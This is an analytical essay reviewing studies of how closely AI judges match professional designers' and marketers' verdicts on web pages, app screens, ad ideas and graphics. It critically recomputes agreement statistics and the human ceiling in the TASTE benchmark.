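Later systems seem to be much better at checking features. For *EvoWeb* (2026), research engineers checked 300 verdicts from a judge that operates a browser and found 92.0% agreement, counting near misses as partial agreement. But the engineers mostly worked from the judge's screenshots and record of actions, and inspected the application directly in only 39 cases, so they may have missed some of the problems the judge missed. *WebCraftBench* (2026), which grades web applications by testing them, matched human votes on 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%), after other annotators reviewed and corrected the votes. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), an automated judge agreed with human labels on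 83.5% of 726 pass-or-fail criteria and on 13 of 15 pairs.

These figures come from different pages and labels, so they don't show exactly how much judges have improved since 2025. But they suggest that the failure to verify features was largely a limitation of the older systems. They are much weaker evidence about visual design, because a page can pass every functional test and still look bad.

### What the web page labels measure

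The 14-point gap is only as meaningful as the labels used to measure it. *WebDevJudge* used two of its own authors as annotators, and their backgrounds were in computer science and software engineering, not design. Under the guidelines, they were to put working features ahead of looks unless the request asked for a focus on design. They were to choose by looks when both pages worked well, and to use the rubric to settle difficult cases. A designer choosing a page for a client might weigh features and looks quite differently.

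The rise in agreement from 65% to 92% also means that the labels partly reflect the rubric, which is why consensual assessment bans rubrics. The two figures come from different samples, of 100 and 50 pairs.

With ties excluded, so that both annotators had picked a better page, the rubric made much less difference. They agreed on 91.3% of those pairs without it and 95.5% with it, so the rubric mainly made them more consistent about when to call a tie.

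Ties also account for much of the judges' shortfall. GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels on 83.5% of the 545 pairs that had a winner (about 455 pairs) and on 70.3% of all 654 pairs (about 460). It therefore matched only about 5 of the 109 ties, and the ties it missed make up more than half of its errors. The scoring rule probably contributed, because a difference of just two points out of a possible 65 produced a winner.

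Missing a tie usually matters less than choosing the worse page. If the bank's two login screens are equally good, the bank loses little when a judge picks one. On pairs with a winner, the judge scored 83.5%, about 8 points below the 91.3% that the two annotators reached without a rubric. This comparison is rough because the samples differ and the annotators' figure excludes pairs that either of them called a tie. Li and colleagues also don't say who the people behind the 84.6% figure were, or whether they had the rubrics.

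The study gives good evidence that AI judges from 2025 were worse than people with software backgrounds at assessing interactive web pages, but it doesn't directly compare the judges with professional designers.

### Judging marketing ideas

*Creativity Benchmark* did use professionals. Its 678 participants were mostly strategists, planners, marketers, copywriters and others in advertising, recruited through industry bodies such as D&AD. A small minority worked outside the industry, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

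The participants compared 11,012 pairs of responses from 16 models about 100 brands, including Nike and IKEA. Each response was a single sentence giving an insight of under ten words, a campaign idea of under 50 words, or a "wild" idea of the same length. Without a rubric, the participants picked the better response, marked the two as too similar, or skipped the pair. The test was therefore open-ended, but it covered short written ideas rather than visual or finished work.

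Bhat and colleagues ranked the models with a *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns pairwise results into a strength, $\theta$, for each competitor. The probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The strongest model had a $\theta$ of 0.18 and the weakest -0.27. This difference of 0.45 means that professionals would prefer the strongest model's response to the weakest model's only about 61% of the time.

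Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then compared the same pairs. Each saw every pair in both orders, and if it changed its choice, the researchers recorded a tie. They tried three prompts. One asked for ideas that were unique, unexpected and unforgettable, and another put originality first. The third came from EQ-Bench, a test that includes creative writing, and mentioned elements such as plot and characters, which are poorly suited to judging a ten-word insight about a brand.

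The table shows the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of the models and the professionals' ranking. Each cell lists the correlations for the three prompts in the order above.

| Type of response | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | 0.31 / 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.22 / 0.52 | 0.13 / 0.04 / 0.14 |
| Ideas | 0.48 / 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 / 0.24 |
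| Wild ideas | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.57 | 0.34 / 0.27 / 0.30 |

The correlations range from 0.04 to 0.63, and no prompt was best in every case. The EQ-Bench prompt made GPT-4o agree much more with the professionals on insights but made Claude agree less with them on ideas.

The AI judges shared some preferences, often putting OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals placed it around the middle. The judges differed from each other on other models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash rating Llama 3.1 405B comparatively highly. Bhat and colleagues describe these patterns but give no correlations between judges, so it is hard to say whether the judges agreed more with each other than with the professionals.

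The judges also had much stronger preferences than the professionals. Springboards' *Breaking the Benchmark*, a summary of the study, describes them as "5–10× more confident than humans" but doesn't define confidence. If it means the spread in $\theta$, a judge would prefer the model it rates highest to the one it rates lowest in about 90% to 99% of comparisons, compared with 61% for the professionals.

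Part of this difference would arise even if the AI judges were very good. The professionals' 61% comes from pooling the votes of hundreds of people, whose preferences partly cancel out when their tastes differ. A single art director with firm tastes might look just as confident as an AI judge. The AI judges' strong preferences are still a practical problem, because a company that relies on one judge could see a clear winner where professionals would be almost evenly split.

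The correlations are also hard to interpret because the models' win rates were close, mostly between 45% and 55%. If the votes were spread evenly, each model took part in about 460 comparisons for each type of response, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. A second group of professionals would probably have ranked the models somewhat differently. Participants in the United States, for instance, favoured o3, as the AI judges did, but those in Britain and Australia ranked it lower.

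The study would have been more informative if it had split the professionals into two groups and measured the correlation between their rankings. Without that comparison, it shows that the three judges could not reproduce the professionals' ranking, but it does not show how far they fell short of what another group of professionals would have achieved.

Employees of Springboards, a company that sells creative tools, wrote *Creativity Benchmark*. Its summary advises marketers to "use models for volume, humans for selection", which suits a business whose customers are creative people. An independent replication would therefore be useful, although the participants did not know which model had written each response.

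### Judges released in 2026

At least one study, *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), has tested AI design judges from the second half of 2026. Eleven models designed app screens in Figma, a program that professional designers use, from 84 briefs that called for 783 screens in total. Professional designers compared pairs of the designs without knowing which models had made them.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each scored every design three times on 22 criteria, and the researchers averaged the nine totals. The designers chose the design with the higher average in 76.6% of comparisons. The judges' ranking of the eleven models was also close to the designers', with a Kendall's tau of 0.76.

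These results count against the claim that better prompting doesn't help. With the same judges and designs, agreement depended heavily on what the judges had to score:

| What the judges scored | Agreement with designers | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality only | 65.6% | 0.60 |
| Six broad qualities | 71.2% | 0.73 |
| 22 detailed criteria | 76.6% | 0.76 |

This conflicts with *WebDevJudge* less than it seems to. The *FigmaEval* judges scored each design separately, and rubrics also helped with separate scoring in *WebDevJudge*. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) similarly found that scoring several qualities of a web page matched human votes much better than giving one overall score, partly because single scores produced more ties. The *FigmaEval* criteria also drew on faults that professional designers had found in AI-made designs, so the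 judges' rubric included some of the designers' knowledge.

Huang and colleagues don't report how many designers took part or how often two of them agreed, so it is unclear whether 76.6% is close to professional level. That figure is well above the 62.4% agreement between designers in *DesignPref*, but the tasks were different. The eleven models in *FigmaEval* had win rates from 14% to 78%, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge.

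*AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing information about designers, though with slightly older judges. In the study, 44 professional interface designers, each with at least three years of experience, rated 1,395 web pages, with three designers rating each page. They scored eight qualities, such as colour, typography and layout, from 1 to 5. Seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, rated the same pages. Their rank correlations with the designers' average ratings were between 0.50 and 0.57.

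That sounds mediocre, but the designers did not agree very closely either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37. The average of three designers had a reliability of 0.64, which implies about 0.37 for a single designer. From these figures, one can estimate how well another designer's ratings would correlate with that average:

$$\sqrt{0.37 \times 0.64} \approx 0.49$$

By this rough estimate, the judges followed the designers' average about as well as one more designer would have. This is evidence against the view that AI judges fall short of professionals, at least for ranking pages by general visual quality. The judges were worse at matching the actual scores, with average errors of 0.81 to 1.25 points on the five-point scale.

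AI judges did much worse when they had to find specific flaws. Deng and colleagues planted small faults in typography, layout, spacing, colour or consistency, and showed each judge the original page beside the damaged one. Claude Opus 5 could tell which page was damaged about 91% of the time. But it named exactly the right kinds of fault and marked all the affected areas, with no false alarms, in only 24.7% of cases, the best result of any model. The test is strict, and the main results include no score for designers, so it isn't clear how many designers would have passed.

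A simpler test may be more worrying for anyone who relies on a judge's scores. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max scored pages with and without the planted faults. The overall score stayed the same in 83.5% and 86.4% of cases, respectively, even though the researchers had kept only visible faults. Even the score for the affected quality usually didn't change. Neither model was among the three best at finding the faults, so stronger judges may respond more to them.

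## The view that professionals share no single verdict on design

Researchers on both sides of this dispute measure AI judges against a professional verdict, usually a majority vote or an average score. Others doubt that professionals have a single verdict on design for a judge to match. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trained designers often disagree about which of two designs is better.
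2. They disagree because they have different tastes and priorities, which stay fairly stable from one design to the next.
3. A majority label therefore shows only which taste was more common on the panel, so a judge that picks the other design hasn't made a mistake.

Peng and colleagues argue that professionals share no single verdict on app screens. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, extend this view to advertising, branding and video, where they think disagreement reflects "genuine differences in taste, not measurement error". There is good evidence that designers disagree, but much less evidence that stable taste explains their disagreement.

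### How often designers disagree

Peng and colleagues built *DesignPref* in November 2025 from 100 written descriptions of mobile screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each description into four working screens, which made six pairs per description and 600 in all. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, compared every pair. They chose one screen and said whether it was better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie.

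Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time on average. When the strength of their preference also had to match, agreement fell to 38.6% and alpha fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Much of this drop may come from differences in how designers use the scale. One designer chose the milder options for 6% of pairs of screens and another for 99.5%, so those two could prefer the same screen every time and still rarely give the same answer.

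An agreement rate of 62.4% can also sound worse than it is. If all 600 pairs had split the same way, it would correspond to a vote between 15–5 and 16–4, but the real votes varied a lot. Peng and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 96% or more for 28.5% of pairs. That rate only makes sense as a share of the maximum possible disagreement, in which case it would mean a vote of 12–8 or closer.

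Agreement depended on the type of screen:

| Screen type | Average agreement between two designers |
|---|---|
| Forms | 72% |
| Lists, phone diallers and search | 66–68% |
| Terms pages, cameras, media players and logins | 54–57% |

Chance would give 50% agreement, so designers had very little shared judgment about login screens like the bank's. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more on structured layouts with a clear main action, and less on complex screens with many functions. This explanation fits cameras and media players better than login screens, which are usually simple. The 20 types averaged only 30 pairs each, from five descriptions, so a different set of login screens might have given a different result.

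Agreement was also low in another dataset. In the web-page ratings that Deng and colleagues collected, the reliability of a single designer's rating was between 0.33 and 0.43 for each of the eight visual qualities.

### What they disagree about

Thirteen of the 20 designers came back to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split 10–10 or 11–9. GPT-5 sorted their 1,378 explanations and identified four recurring trade-offs:

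- **Density:** some designers wanted a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more plans or help channels in one view.
- **Style:** some found light, neutral themes more trustworthy, while others found dark or saturated ones more premium.
- **Decoration:** some liked the warmth of large photographs and illustrations, while others preferred restrained layouts that kept attention on the task.
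- **Focus:** some wanted one prominent button, while others wanted more modes and secondary actions and thought sparse screens lacked power.

The bank's two login screens, one white and sparse and the other dark and busier, differ in all four ways. Two competent designers could notice the same things about these screens and still prefer different ones.

These explanations are plausible, but the designers wrote them while looking at their earlier choices. Someone who had chosen almost at random could probably still have found a reason. It would be better evidence of stable taste if a designer's past choices helped predict their choices on new screens.

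### Judges fitted to one person

Peng and colleagues tested this with UIClip, a small model that scores a screenshot against a written description. They trained a separate version for each of 20 designers on that designer's choices for 360 pairs, then tested it on 120 other pairs. For comparison, they trained one version on all 20 designers' choices, a total of 7,200 labels.

They also tried larger models that retrieved eight similar pairs along with designers' judgments of them. These judgments were either those of the designer whose choices the model had to predict or an average across all 20 designers. The table shows how often each judge correctly predicted a designer's choice.

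| Judge | That designer's labels | Pooled labels | No labels from these designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIClip | 60.2% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5 | 58.9% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.8% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 56.2% | 53.7% |

UIClip did better with 360 labels from one designer than with 7,200 pooled labels, which suggests that designers have some stable preferences of their own. If they differed only through random error, the larger pool should have been more useful. With 360 labels drawn at random from the pool, UIClip scored 56.7%.

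The effect is small, though. The gain of 2.7 percentage points over the larger pool is about three more correct predictions out of 120 per designer. Every designer's test also used the same 120 pairs, which came from only 20 screen descriptions.

When the strength of preference counted, the pooled version of UIClip got 41.2% of answers exactly right and the personal versions got 34.4%. Always answering "B is better" would have scored about 38.6% if the test pairs had the same mix of answers as the whole dataset.

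A designer agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 62.4% of the time, so the colleague's choices would also have predicted the designer's better than any of these judges did. The fitted models captured a little of each person's taste but missed much of what designers have in common.

In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on about 300 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. Experts with at least five years of professional experience used a written rubric to score the ideas on six qualities. Their agreement (alpha) was often close to zero, and it was -0.23 when they rated the need for natural language processing products. They agreed more on innovativeness, with alphas of 0.33 for those products and 0.46 for materials chemistry products.

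The researchers then gave AI judges up to nine examples scored either by the expert whose scores the judge had to predict or by other experts. The table shows alpha between GPT-5 mini's scores and those of the expert it had to predict.

| Quality | Examples from other experts | Examples from the same expert |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | -0.083 | 0.084 |
| Technical validity | -0.042 | -0.012 |
| Innovativeness | 0.235 | 0.233 |
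| Competitive advantage | -0.028 | -0.119 |
| Need validity | 0.189 | 0.404 |
| Market size | 0.048 | 0.257 |

Personal examples helped most with need validity and market size, where the experts' average scores also varied especially widely. This suggests that the judge partly learned how strict each expert was. One expert gave an idea for customising medical-records software a 2 for innovativeness. A judge given that expert's examples also gave it a 2, while a judge given other experts' examples gave it a 4, although both judges described the idea in much the same way.

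Differences in strictness probably don't explain the whole result. Hirota and colleagues also compared the ideas that each judge and expert scored above their own median, which largely removes those differences. Personal examples still gave a closer match than other people's examples on five of the six qualities. Other people's examples worked slightly better on innovativeness, where the experts' standards were already more alike.

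Hirota and colleagues also argue that the experts agreed better on which ideas were above average than on exact scores. They measured this with the same overlap formula as the top-set test for the milk-frother sketches. But on this measure, two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would overlap by about a third on average, while their expected alpha would be zero. Some of the reported overlaps, such as 0.33 and 0.43, are close to chance.

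Researchers have applied the same approach to fiction. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for fitting models to individual readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a model to each reader and sorted the readers into two groups by what seemed to drive their preferences. General readers mostly fell into one group, and critics and other experts into the other.

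That is some evidence against the view that professionals share no verdict, because it suggests that experts' tastes are closer to each other's than to the public's. But the experts and general readers came from different datasets and judged different texts, which may explain some of the split.

### Taste and inconsistency

None of the designers in *DesignPref* judged the same pair twice, so the study can't show how much of their disagreement came from individual inconsistency. Inconsistency may explain a fair amount of it, because the researchers planned about 90 minutes for the 600 comparisons, or about nine seconds each, and noticed designers changing their answers while deciding. They list personal uncertainty among the study's limitations.

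Psychologists distinguish *private taste*, which is stable but differs between people, from *shared taste*. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* predicted that shared taste would be weaker for abstract art than for faces. To separate private taste from inconsistency, researchers ask people to judge the same things twice, then compare how closely different people agree with how closely each person's two sets of judgments match.

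*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* had people rate photographs of unfamiliar faces twice. For gender, the correlation was 0.87 between a person's two sets of ratings and 0.79 between different people's ratings, so nearly all of the stable judgment was shared. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, which leaves much more room for private taste. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset on personal taste in images, includes a similar check that shows 12 items in each category twice.

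Having the designers repeat their judgments could greatly change how their results are interpreted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

Suppose designers are equally inconsistent and repeat only 68% of their own choices. Two designers with identical tastes would then agree only 68% of the time, because each would differ from the other as often as from their own earlier answers. Inconsistency alone would produce 32% disagreement, compared with the 37.6% that Peng and colleagues observed. If designers instead repeated 90% of their choices, most of the disagreement would reflect stable differences in taste.

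The 68% figure isn't a good estimate for designers, because it comes from a small group who did a different task and could also call the answers about the same. But without a repeat test, either account could be right. Stable differences also needn't mean that designers fall into camps with rival tastes. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, found no sign of such camps among ten graphic designers.

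### The Human Creativity Benchmark

The benchmark Hopkins and colleagues published in June 2026 covers five kinds of work: landing pages, desktop apps, ad images, brand images and product videos. It divides the creative process into *ideation*, when designers look for a direction, *mockup*, when they develop it, and *refinement*, when they make final corrections.

The 28 evaluators were independent creative professionals from 13 countries. For each prompt, they compared the work of four AI models in pairs and explained their choices. They then rated each piece from 1 to 5 for usability, visual appeal and how well it followed the prompt. Hopkins and colleagues count about 15,000 judgments, made up of 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written responses. The released data contains only 3,174 pairwise choices.

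The researchers conclude that professionals tend to agree about technical correctness and visual hierarchy (whether the layout draws attention to the right things first), and disagree mostly about aesthetic direction and conceptual risk. They report consistently higher agreement on following the prompt than on visual appeal, but do not give an agreement figure for each criterion, so their main claim is difficult to check from the paper.

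They do report agreement by stage, using *Kendall's W*, which measures how closely several people's rankings match. It runs from 0 to 1, but five people who ranked at random would still average 0.2. For $m$ people whose rankings have no ties, the average rank correlation between two of them is

$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

The table applies this to the two kinds of work for which the paper discusses $W$ at every stage. It assumes five evaluators for each kind of work, as in the study's design.

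| Stage | Ad images: $W$ | Ad images: correlation | Landing pages: $W$ | Landing pages: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.484 | 0.36 |
| Mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.12 |
| Refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.333 | 0.17 |

Agreement on ad images rose as evaluators turned to details they could check. Typography came up in 3% of their comments at ideation and about 34% at refinement. On landing pages, agreement fell after ideation. Hopkins and colleagues explain that all the models were producing acceptable pages by refinement, so evaluators chose by personal preference.

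That could be right, but people with the same taste also disagree more when two designs are close in quality. For landing pages, the models' ratings did not differ significantly at either the mockup or refinement stage. The drop in agreement could therefore reflect harder choices as well as different tastes, and the study reports no repeat judgments that would help separate the two explanations.

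Agreement on the ratings was generally low. The paper gives 60 alphas, one for each model at each stage. Their median is 0.14, and they range from -0.13 to 0.77. Each alpha covers only one model's work on a handful of prompts, so the individual values are very unreliable. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the small group of evaluators limits the statistical strength of their results.

The preferred model also changed with the design stage. Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its landing-page comparisons at ideation, Gemini 3.1 Pro led at mockup with 69%, and Claude led again at refinement with 60%. A single ranking would not show these changes, even if every designer had the same taste.

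Contra, a network for independent creative workers, has a commercial interest in the result. All five authors list it as an affiliation, and its Contra Labs business sells professionals' judgments to AI companies. Contra Labs' *Creative Human Data* offers access to more than a million experts to train models in "style, tone, and taste". Companies would have less reason to buy this service if AI judges could determine creative quality on their own. Contra also says it wants all creative AI tools to be judged against the benchmark. However, other researchers can use the public data to check some of the findings.

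### Clients still need one decision

A bank can release only one login screen, even if its designers disagree. If 15 out of 20 designers prefer version A and the bank has no other evidence, version A is the safer choice. An AI judge that predicts such votes is useful even if the other five designers aren't wrong. An 11–9 vote is a much weaker guide, because another 20 designers could easily reverse it.

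Professionals also agree more about flaws that someone has already fixed. For *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), 21 designers at a large technology company ranked pairs of AI-made screens and revised other screens by hand. Six experts in human–computer interaction then judged a sample of pairs without knowing the designers' preferences. They agreed with the designer on 49.2% of the ranked pairs, which is about chance, but they preferred the designer's revision to the original screen 76.1% of the time.

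The comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the researchers had filtered out the worst screens before the ranking task. It also covered only 64 revisions. Still, the result suggests professionals can often recognise an improvement even when they can't agree on the better of two unrelated designs. An AI judge can be wrong about such improvements. The Qwen judges tested by Deng and colleagues gave most pages the same overall score before and after someone damaged them, and differences in taste do little to explain that.

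People who doubt there is a single verdict can accept all this and still recommend scoring matters of taste separately from criteria on which professionals largely agree. An AI judge would first check the agreed criteria, such as whether the text is readable and the screen follows the brief. On matters of taste, it would report how opinion is likely to divide or follow the preferences of whoever makes the decision. For example, the bank could reject any login screen with an illegible button, then let its head of design choose between the white version and the dark one.

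Hopkins and colleagues similarly recommend that models that make designs be reliable where professionals agree and adjustable where they don't. Their evaluators' comments suggest that people already judge in roughly this way. The evaluators treated usability as a minimum requirement, distinguished among acceptable designs by how well they followed the prompt, and decided close contests on visual appeal. At the refinement stage, designs rated 5 for usability finished in the top two 84% of the time, compared with 10% for those rated 1.

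In practice, the two kinds of criteria are hard to separate. At the same stage, ratings of usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.818. The more attractive designs may really have been more usable, or the evaluators may have rated designs as more usable because they liked them. In the second case, asking for separate scores would not produce independent judgments.

Some shared preferences are also hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 2.8 million texts with outcomes such as prizes, publication and readers' votes. They predicted these outcomes in three ways: with programs that checked the text, with those programs plus written criteria, and with a model trained directly on the texts and outcomes.

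The trained model predicted preferences that the programs and written criteria missed. Together, the programs and criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The study did not include visual design, but if design is similar, a checklist combined with one client's taste would miss some preferences that professionals share but struggle to explain.

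## How much agreement on design is possible

If designers often disagree with each other, an AI judge cannot agree closely with all of them. A low score may mean that the judge is poor, or that nobody could have scored much higher. Finding out which requires several designers' votes on the same pairs, which Zhu and colleagues published in *TASTE* in May 2026. The off-the-shelf judges they tested barely beat chance, and the designers did not agree with each other much more often. The paper's estimate of the human ceiling hides this low agreement because it counts each designer's agreement with their own vote.

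### The two panels

Zhu and colleagues recruited ten professional designers through Contra, the network Hopkins and colleagues also used. The designers had 4 to 10 years of experience in areas such as brand identity, web design and advertising, and earned about $90 an hour. They judged posters, logos, flyers and similar graphics from four image models released between December 2025 and February 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

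The researchers split the designers at random into two panels of five. One panel saw briefs that gave the purpose of the graphic and its intended style, and judged mainly aesthetic qualities. The other saw briefs that gave the purpose and a literal description of the layout, and judged mainly whether the image followed them. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 briefs. For each brief, all five designers on the panel compared the four images in pairs, with no ties allowed. That makes six pairs per brief, 480 per criterion and 4,320 in all, each with five votes.

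The researchers then turned each designer's six choices into a ranking. None of the 3,600 sets of choices contained a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would produce a circle 62.5% of the time, so the designers weren't clicking at random. But even careful people are usually inconsistent when some options are close, and the interface may have enforced consistent answers. The lack of circles is therefore weak evidence that a designer would make the same choices a week later.

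### Agreement by criterion

The table shows the average Kendall's tau between two designers on the same panel. Since the rankings have no ties, tau converts into the share of pairs that two designers put in the same order.

| Criterion | Panel | Tau | Two designers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered text (is the requested wording there and correct?) | Description | 0.224 | 61% |
| Spatial accuracy | Description | 0.182 | 59% |
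| Overall preference | Description | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference | Aesthetics | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | Aesthetics | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colour accuracy | Description | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | Aesthetics | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typography (choice of font, spacing and so on) | Aesthetics | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | Aesthetics | 0.103 | 55% |

All nine figures are very low, but too high for random ranking to be a plausible explanation. On colour harmony, two professionals agreed on 55% of pairs, barely above chance.

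Designers agreed most on whether the image contained the right words in the right places, which they could check against the brief. Hopkins and colleagues reported a similar pattern. In *TASTE*, different people judged the two groups of criteria, but that seems unlikely to explain much of the gap in agreement, because agreement on overall preference was almost the same within each panel. With only 80 briefs per criterion, each tau has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the order of neighbouring rows means little, but the difference between rendered text and colour harmony is probably real.

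For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew random groups of five people and four items from three older datasets and computed the same measure.

| What people ranked | Average tau | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.144 | 57% |
| Graphic design, average of the nine criteria | 0.152 | 58% |
| Films | 0.216 | 61% |
| Photo-style AI images | 0.302 | 65% |

The paper likens agreement among designers to agreement among people rating films. Measured by average tau, designers' agreement reached that level only for rendered text, and overall it was closer to agreement among people ranking sushi. These comparisons are loose because the items in one dataset may have been closer in quality than those in another.

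### Nine judges near chance

Zhu and colleagues tested nine off-the-shelf systems against the panel majority. Three were small scoring models, two of them trained on people's choices between AI-generated images. The other six were open-weight language models that can read images, with at most about 33 billion parameters. These models were far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how well the best AI judges could do.

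The six language models saw the brief, a short description of the criterion and both images. Because such models often favour whichever image comes first or second, each saw every pair twice, in opposite orders. If a model chose the same image both times, its verdict counted as right or wrong. If it chose the same position both times, and so a different image, it scored half a point, as if it had tossed a coin. For a model that follows position on a share $b$ of pairs and agrees with the panel on a share $c$ of the rest, the total is

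$$\text{score} = 0.5\,b + c\,(1-b)$$

| Judge | Verdicts that followed position | Agreement on the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.9% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.1% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.9% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 86.8% | 65.6% | 50.9% |

HPSv2.1 scored highest of the nine, at 54.3%, and LAION-Aesthetic-V2 scored lowest, at 49.9%. HPSv2.1 is a scoring model trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI images.

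Models that followed position more often also agreed with designers more on their remaining verdicts. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that some models detect quality differences fairly well but judge too many pairs by position. A simpler explanation is that a model whose verdict changes with image order on 87% of pairs is probably consistent only where one image is clearly better, and designers would agree more on those pairs too. The 55–66% agreement on remaining verdicts therefore comes from a different, probably easier set of pairs for each model, and is weak evidence of which model judges design better.

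The Kimi row is also inconsistent. Its first two figures imply a score of 52.1%, but the reported score is 50.9%, which implies about 57% agreement on the surviving verdicts. The researchers may have averaged over criteria without allowing for how few verdicts survived in each. If Kimi's agreement is 57%, the link between position and agreement is noticeably weaker.

A model can also change its verdict out of indecision rather than position bias. A model that guessed at random each time would choose the same position twice on half of all pairs. Gemma and the largest Qwen model did so on slightly less than half, so indecision alone could explain their changes of verdict.

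The three scoring models had a different disadvantage because they received at most the paragraph about the graphic's purpose, and never the description of the layout. LAION-Aesthetic-V2 received no text at all, so it could not check the rendered words against the ones the client had asked for, and it agreed with the panel on only 41.1% of pairs for rendered text.

### The human ceiling

A score of 54% looks dreadful beside the 74.1% that Zhu and colleagues give as the level of a single designer. That figure is too high. A better one follows from how the five votes divided over all 4,320 pairs:

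- 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs
- 4–1 on 36.1%
- 3–2 on 46.6%

Apart from the 74.1%, which appears in the paper, the results in the rest of this derivation are new calculations from the paper's vote splits.

Start with how often two random designers agree. Five designers form ten possible twosomes. After a 5–0 vote, all ten agree. After a 4–1 vote, the four in the majority form six twosomes that agree, so the rate is 0.6. After a 3–2 vote, three twosomes agree within the majority and one within the minority, so the rate is 0.4. Over all pairs of images,

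$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.6 + 0.466 \times 0.4 = 0.576$$

Two designers therefore agree 57.6% of the time, less than the 62.4% that Peng and colleagues found for app screens.

An AI judge has to match the majority, which is easier than matching one person. Zhu and colleagues describe their ceiling as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. Their formula, however, divides the number of votes for the winning image by five:

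$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.6 = 0.741$$

This is the share of designers who voted with the majority of all five, including themselves. A designer's own vote helps to decide which image wins, and on a 3–2 split it can decide the result alone. The formula would give a high figure even for a panel that knew nothing. Five people tossing coins split 5–0 on 6.25% of pairs, 4–1 on 31.25% and 3–2 on 62.5%, so their "ceiling" would be

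$$0.0625 \times 1 + 0.3125 \times 0.8 + 0.625 \times 0.6 = 0.6875$$

No judge could match coin tosses more than half the time, so a valid ceiling for this panel has to be 50%.

The correct calculation removes each designer in turn and compares that person's vote with the other four:

- After a 5–0 vote, the other four are unanimous and the designer agrees with them. The rate is 1.
- After a 4–1 vote, a designer from the majority (chance 0.8) faces a 3–1 vote in their favour and agrees. The lone dissenter faces a 4–0 vote against and disagrees. The rate is 0.8.
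- After a 3–2 vote, a designer from the majority (chance 0.6) leaves the others tied at 2–2, which counts as half. A designer from the minority faces a 3–1 vote against. The rate is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$.

The total is

$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 = 0.602$$

For five coin-tossers, this method gives exactly 0.5, as it should.

One mismatch remains. The AI judges faced the majority of five designers, while each designer here faces only four colleagues. A fairer comparison is a sixth designer who joins from outside, which requires an assumption about how opinion varies from pair to pair. Let $p$ be the share of all designers who would choose image A. A common choice, the *beta-binomial model*, assumes that $p$ follows a symmetric beta distribution with one parameter, $a$. A large $a$ means that most pairs divide designers almost evenly, and a small one means that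 most have a clear favourite. Under this model, two random designers agree with probability

$$\frac{a+1}{2a+1}$$

Setting this equal to 0.576 gives $a = 0.424/0.152 \approx 2.79$. The model then predicts 5–0 votes on 17.4% of pairs, 4–1 on 35.8% and 3–2 on 46.8%, which is close to the real splits.

If $k$ of the five designers chose an image, the chance that a sixth would choose it too is

$$\frac{k+a}{5+2a}$$

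That comes to 0.736 after a 5–0 vote, 0.642 after 4–1 and 0.547 after 3–2. Weighting by the real splits,

$$0.173 \times 0.736 + 0.361 \times 0.642 + 0.466 \times 0.547 = 0.614$$

The human ceiling in *TASTE* is about 61%. This estimate is based on only ten designers and a model that treats them as interchangeable, so it could easily be off by a few percentage points for another group.

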